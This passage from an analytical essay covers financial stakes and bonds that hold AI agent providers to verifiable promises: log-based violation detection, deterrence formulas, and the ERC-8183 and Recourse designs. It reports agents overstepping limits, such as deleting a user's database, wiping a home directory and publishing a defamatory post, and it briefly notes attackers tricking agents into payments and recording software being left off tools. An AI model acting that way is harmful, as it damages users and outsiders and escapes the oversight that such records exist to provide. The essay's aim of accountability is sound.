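AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violations, so it raises the overall figures. When an attacker tricks an agent into sending money to a stranger, the stranger's account number appears in the log. Customer-service rules more often require the customer to agree first, and an ordinary log may contain that agreement only as conversation. The customer-service figures of 18% and 60% are therefore more relevant than the totals to someone buying a customer-service agent.

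Free text also causes most of the false alarms. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, but the system flagged the email because the address was not on the structured list.

The labels are another source of error. Three AI models decided by majority vote which runs in τ³-bench and ClawsBench contained violations. Two people who checked 30 ClawsBench runs found five violations, only one of which the models had found.

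Hua and colleagues also considered nine real incidents. A promise to get permission before destructive actions could have caught Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database, if Replit had labelled the database tool as destructive and recorded its use. The same promise would have helped less when an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol wiped a user's home directory with a mistyped command, because the system can check whether the user approved that exact command but not which files the command will delete.

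### The assumption of honest recording

All these results assume that the provider installs the recording software unmodified wherever the agent can use a tool, and that the agent cannot bypass it. A provider willing to break its promises might also leave one tool unrecorded, and the signed fingerprints would not reveal this because they only detect changes to the log.

Xu suggests running agents inside secure areas of a processor that can prove which code is running, so a user could check that the recording software is the approved version. An outside auditor could do a similar check less automatically. The verifier must also be honest, unless the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that the check was done correctly. Hua and colleagues suggest such a proof but did not build one.

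### How large the stake has to be

Suppose a provider gains *g* by breaking a promise, for example by letting its agent skip a confirmation step. It loses a stake of *S* if it is caught, and the chance of that is *q*. If it keeps the gain either way, breaking the promise is worth, on average,

*g − q × S*

The provider has nothing to gain from breaking the promise if this is zero or less, which requires

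*S ≥ g / q*

At a detection rate of 63.6%, the stake has to be about 1.57 times the gain. At 79.8%, 1.25 times is enough.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) applies this reasoning to false reports in supply chains and adds that a smaller stake is enough if being caught also cancels the gain. The condition is then *S ≥ g × (1 − q) / q*. False alarms raise the required stake, because an honest provider sometimes loses its stake too. *BE-CTDE* (2026) shows that deterrence depends on the gap between how often the system flags cheats and how often it flags honest agents. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes *S ≥ g / (q − f)*.

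| Smallest stake that deters | Ordinary records | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the gain | 1.57*g* | 1.25*g* |
| Being caught cancels the gain | 0.57*g* | 0.25*g* |
| Provider keeps the gain, with false alarms | 1.76*g* | 1.38*g* |
| Provider keeps the gain, customer service only | 5.6*g* | 1.67*g* |
| Provider keeps the gain, one victim in ten files a claim | 15.7*g* | 12.5*g* |

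The last row shows that a rule can catch a violation only if somebody files a challenge. Users may not notice, or may not think $270 worth the trouble. A deliberate cheat will also look for violations that the rules miss, and no stake is large enough to deter a violation that has no chance of being caught. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, estimates the chance of detection separately for each kind of misconduct. For manipulated timing, the estimate is about zero under its lightest checks and 90% or more under its strictest.

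In the Carnegie Mellon system, *S* is the payout for one session, but the reserve must also be large enough to cover every claim. If a provider saves $20 by skipping a confirmation in each of 1,000 sessions, a payout of about $31 per claim cancels the gain, provided the reserve can cover about 636 claims, or $20,000 in all. With a reserve of $5,000, the provider could lose at most $5,000 and would still come out at least $15,000 ahead.

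### Corner-cutting and accidents

The condition compares the stake with what the provider gains, so it works better for deliberate violations than for accidents. If an agent accidentally deletes a customer's database, the provider has gained only what it saved by being less careful, and most of the time that carelessness causes no accident and brings no penalty.

For the small operator with the $100,000 safety check, a stake on the precaution can be about one sixty-seventh the size of a stake on the result. If the operator promises that a reviewer will approve every risky action, breaking the promise saves $100,000 a year, so at a detection rate of 63.6% a stake of about $157,000 is enough. If it promises instead that its agent will not cause the $10 million loss, the stake must be larger because the check lowers the chance of that loss by only 1.5 percentage points. Leaving aside the operator's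 other assets, the stake would have to be $100,000 ÷ (0.015 × 0.636), or about $10.5 million.

A program can also check a log to see whether a reviewer approved an action. But if an accident happened despite the review, the smaller stake would do little for the victims, and a fixed payout may have little to do with what they lost.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a rival system, Recourse, that tries to match the payout to the loss. In the paper's example, an agent deletes too much of a database, which first triggers a restore from backup. The provider's bond then pays up to $1,000 for the rows still missing and the downtime. Claims with incomplete evidence go to arbitrators. Recourse excludes leaks of private data, irreversible payments and damage to reputation because nobody can reliably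 limit or measure them in advance.

In simulated database failures, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and restored data. A trusted company holding the same deposit under the same payout rules did just as well. The blockchain therefore adds nothing to the compensation itself, but it is useful when the provider and the customer cannot agree on anyone to hold the money.

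### Draft standards and actual use

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a technical standard proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, which sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from its clients, and the third stores evidence from outside checks. The identity is a digital token linked to the blockchain address that controls the agent, but it need not reveal which person or company is behind that address.

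*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, draft, February 2026) sets rules for paying agents for jobs. A client locks up the fee, an agent submits its work, and only an evaluator can mark the job as complete. If the evaluator rejects the work, the client gets the fee back, but the refund does not cover any damage the agent did while doing the job. According to CryptoSlate, there is also no settled way to verify that a job was done properly.

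Most figures on use come from companies that hope to profit from it. RNWY, which sells trust scores for agents, counts more than 150,000 registered agents and says ERC-8004 has been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. Virtuals Protocol, whose staff helped write ERC-8183, claims over $3 million in transactions among more than 3,400 agents on its earlier system (cited in Antoine, 2026, *The Commerce Layer*), an average of less than $1,000 per agent.

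Registering an agent costs little, and registration is weak evidence that anyone uses the safeguards. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) cites one participant's count of 12 requests for dispute resolution among 96,475 registered agents. The *ERC-8183* discussion thread describes an evaluation service that was still on a test network and required no stake. None of these figures measures how often providers lose a stake because their agents harmed someone.

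### Who should get a forfeited bond?

ERC-8183 does not specify what happens to a provider's bond when work goes wrong. According to Moonbeam, the designs under discussion would destroy, or "burn," the bond, as Ethereum does with slashed stakes. Moonbeam wants the bond to compensate the client instead, up to the damage that the evaluator finds. Moonbeam has an interest in the outcome because it is building a service that would do this. It had not deployed its contracts as of September 2026.

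The provider loses the same sum whether the stake is paid to the client or burned. But a client who will be paid has a reason to file a claim, which raises the chance of detection and lowers the stake required. Burning makes more sense on Ethereum, where a double vote threatens the whole network and has no single victim.

Burning forfeited deposits prevents one kind of fraud. If the money goes to the client instead, a provider can pose as a client, break the rule and collect its own deposit before real victims do.

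With Moonbeam's limit on the payment, a provider can also profit from causing damage. Suppose a provider gains $1,000 by doing $1,000 of damage and has a 63.6% chance of being caught. If it forfeits only $1,000 when caught, its expected loss is $636, which leaves an expected profit of $364. A better rule would take about $1,572 from the provider, pay the client $1,000 and burn the remaining $572.

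### Rules that need judgement, and victims outside the contract

No program can reliably tell from a log whether a blog post is defamatory. Hua and colleagues concede that their system could not have judged the coding agent's attack on the software maintainer. Arbitrators could decide such cases, though more slowly and at greater cost. Often a provider can also replace the judgement with a rule that a program can check, such as requiring a person to approve each post before publication. In the maintainer's case the operator had reportedly not read the post, so this rule would at least have given someone a chance to stop it.

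Even rules that look precise can take judgement to apply. One test agent broke a rule that required it to read files before sharing them outside the company, but the user had named the file and asked the agent to share it. Seven of the 22 false alarms with structured records came from ambiguities like this.

The maintainer also could not have filed a challenge, because only the registered user of a session can do so. Someone outside the session has no signed fingerprints and may not know which agent was involved. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was the only user, so only OpenAI could have filed a challenge.

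Websites could solve part of this by admitting only agents whose deposits name the website as a possible claimant. If an agent then flooded the site with requests, the site could use its own records to claim from the deposit. An agent that breaks in with stolen login details bypasses this requirement, so its victim still has to sue.

### New names and empty reserves

Anyone can abandon an agent's blockchain identity and create another. Gatta and colleagues show that a good reputation may then encourage theft as well as deter it, because clients trust a reputable agent with more money.

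A cash stake works better, because an agent that changes its name doesn't get the money back. Suppose an agent could steal half of the money it handles and earns a 5% fee for honest work. If starting again costs nothing and the agent's controller ignores future business, the stake has to be at least 45% of the money handled. Proof of identity could reduce the required stake. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* describes a network that can restrict clients and evaluators to verified humans. To keep a cheat from returning, the network would have to apply the same check to whoever controls the provider.

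A single fault can also empty a reserve. If a bad update makes an agent break the same promise for 50 users, a reserve of 1 ETH pays the first ten to file, and the others wait until somebody adds money. Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness in Recourse, where a bond worth ten maximum payouts covered eight simultaneous failures in their simulation but not 16.

They would block any new action unless the bond can cover it along with everything still outstanding. The provider then has to add money as its business grows, or slow down. This also makes it harder for a provider to drain the reserve by filing claims against itself. To deter this, Hua and colleagues rely on the reserve being public and on draining it ruining the provider's reputation, but a provider that can return under a new name has less reason to care about its reputation.

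### The cost and size of stakes

Locked money earns nothing for the provider's business, and the cost of carrying a bond could exceed the benefit of the small operator's safety check. But when the stake secures the check itself, a $157,000 stake costs about $4,700 a year at 3% and less than $16,000 at 10%, while society gains $50,000 a year from the check. A smart contract could also pay interest on the deposit, as Gatta and colleagues suggest. Hua and colleagues mention using one deposit to back several promises, but then one fault could more easily leave other users unprotected.

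A stake can't exceed what someone is willing to lock up. A surety could post the stake for a small provider, but neither is likely to lock up $10 million for one small company's agent, let alone the $100 billion that a flaw in a widely used model might cost. For losses that large, a stake can only be a first payment, made quickly while insurers and courts deal with the rest. A user who collects $270 from the contract should still be able to sue for the remaining loss, but the provider's terms of service may cap that claim at a year's fees.
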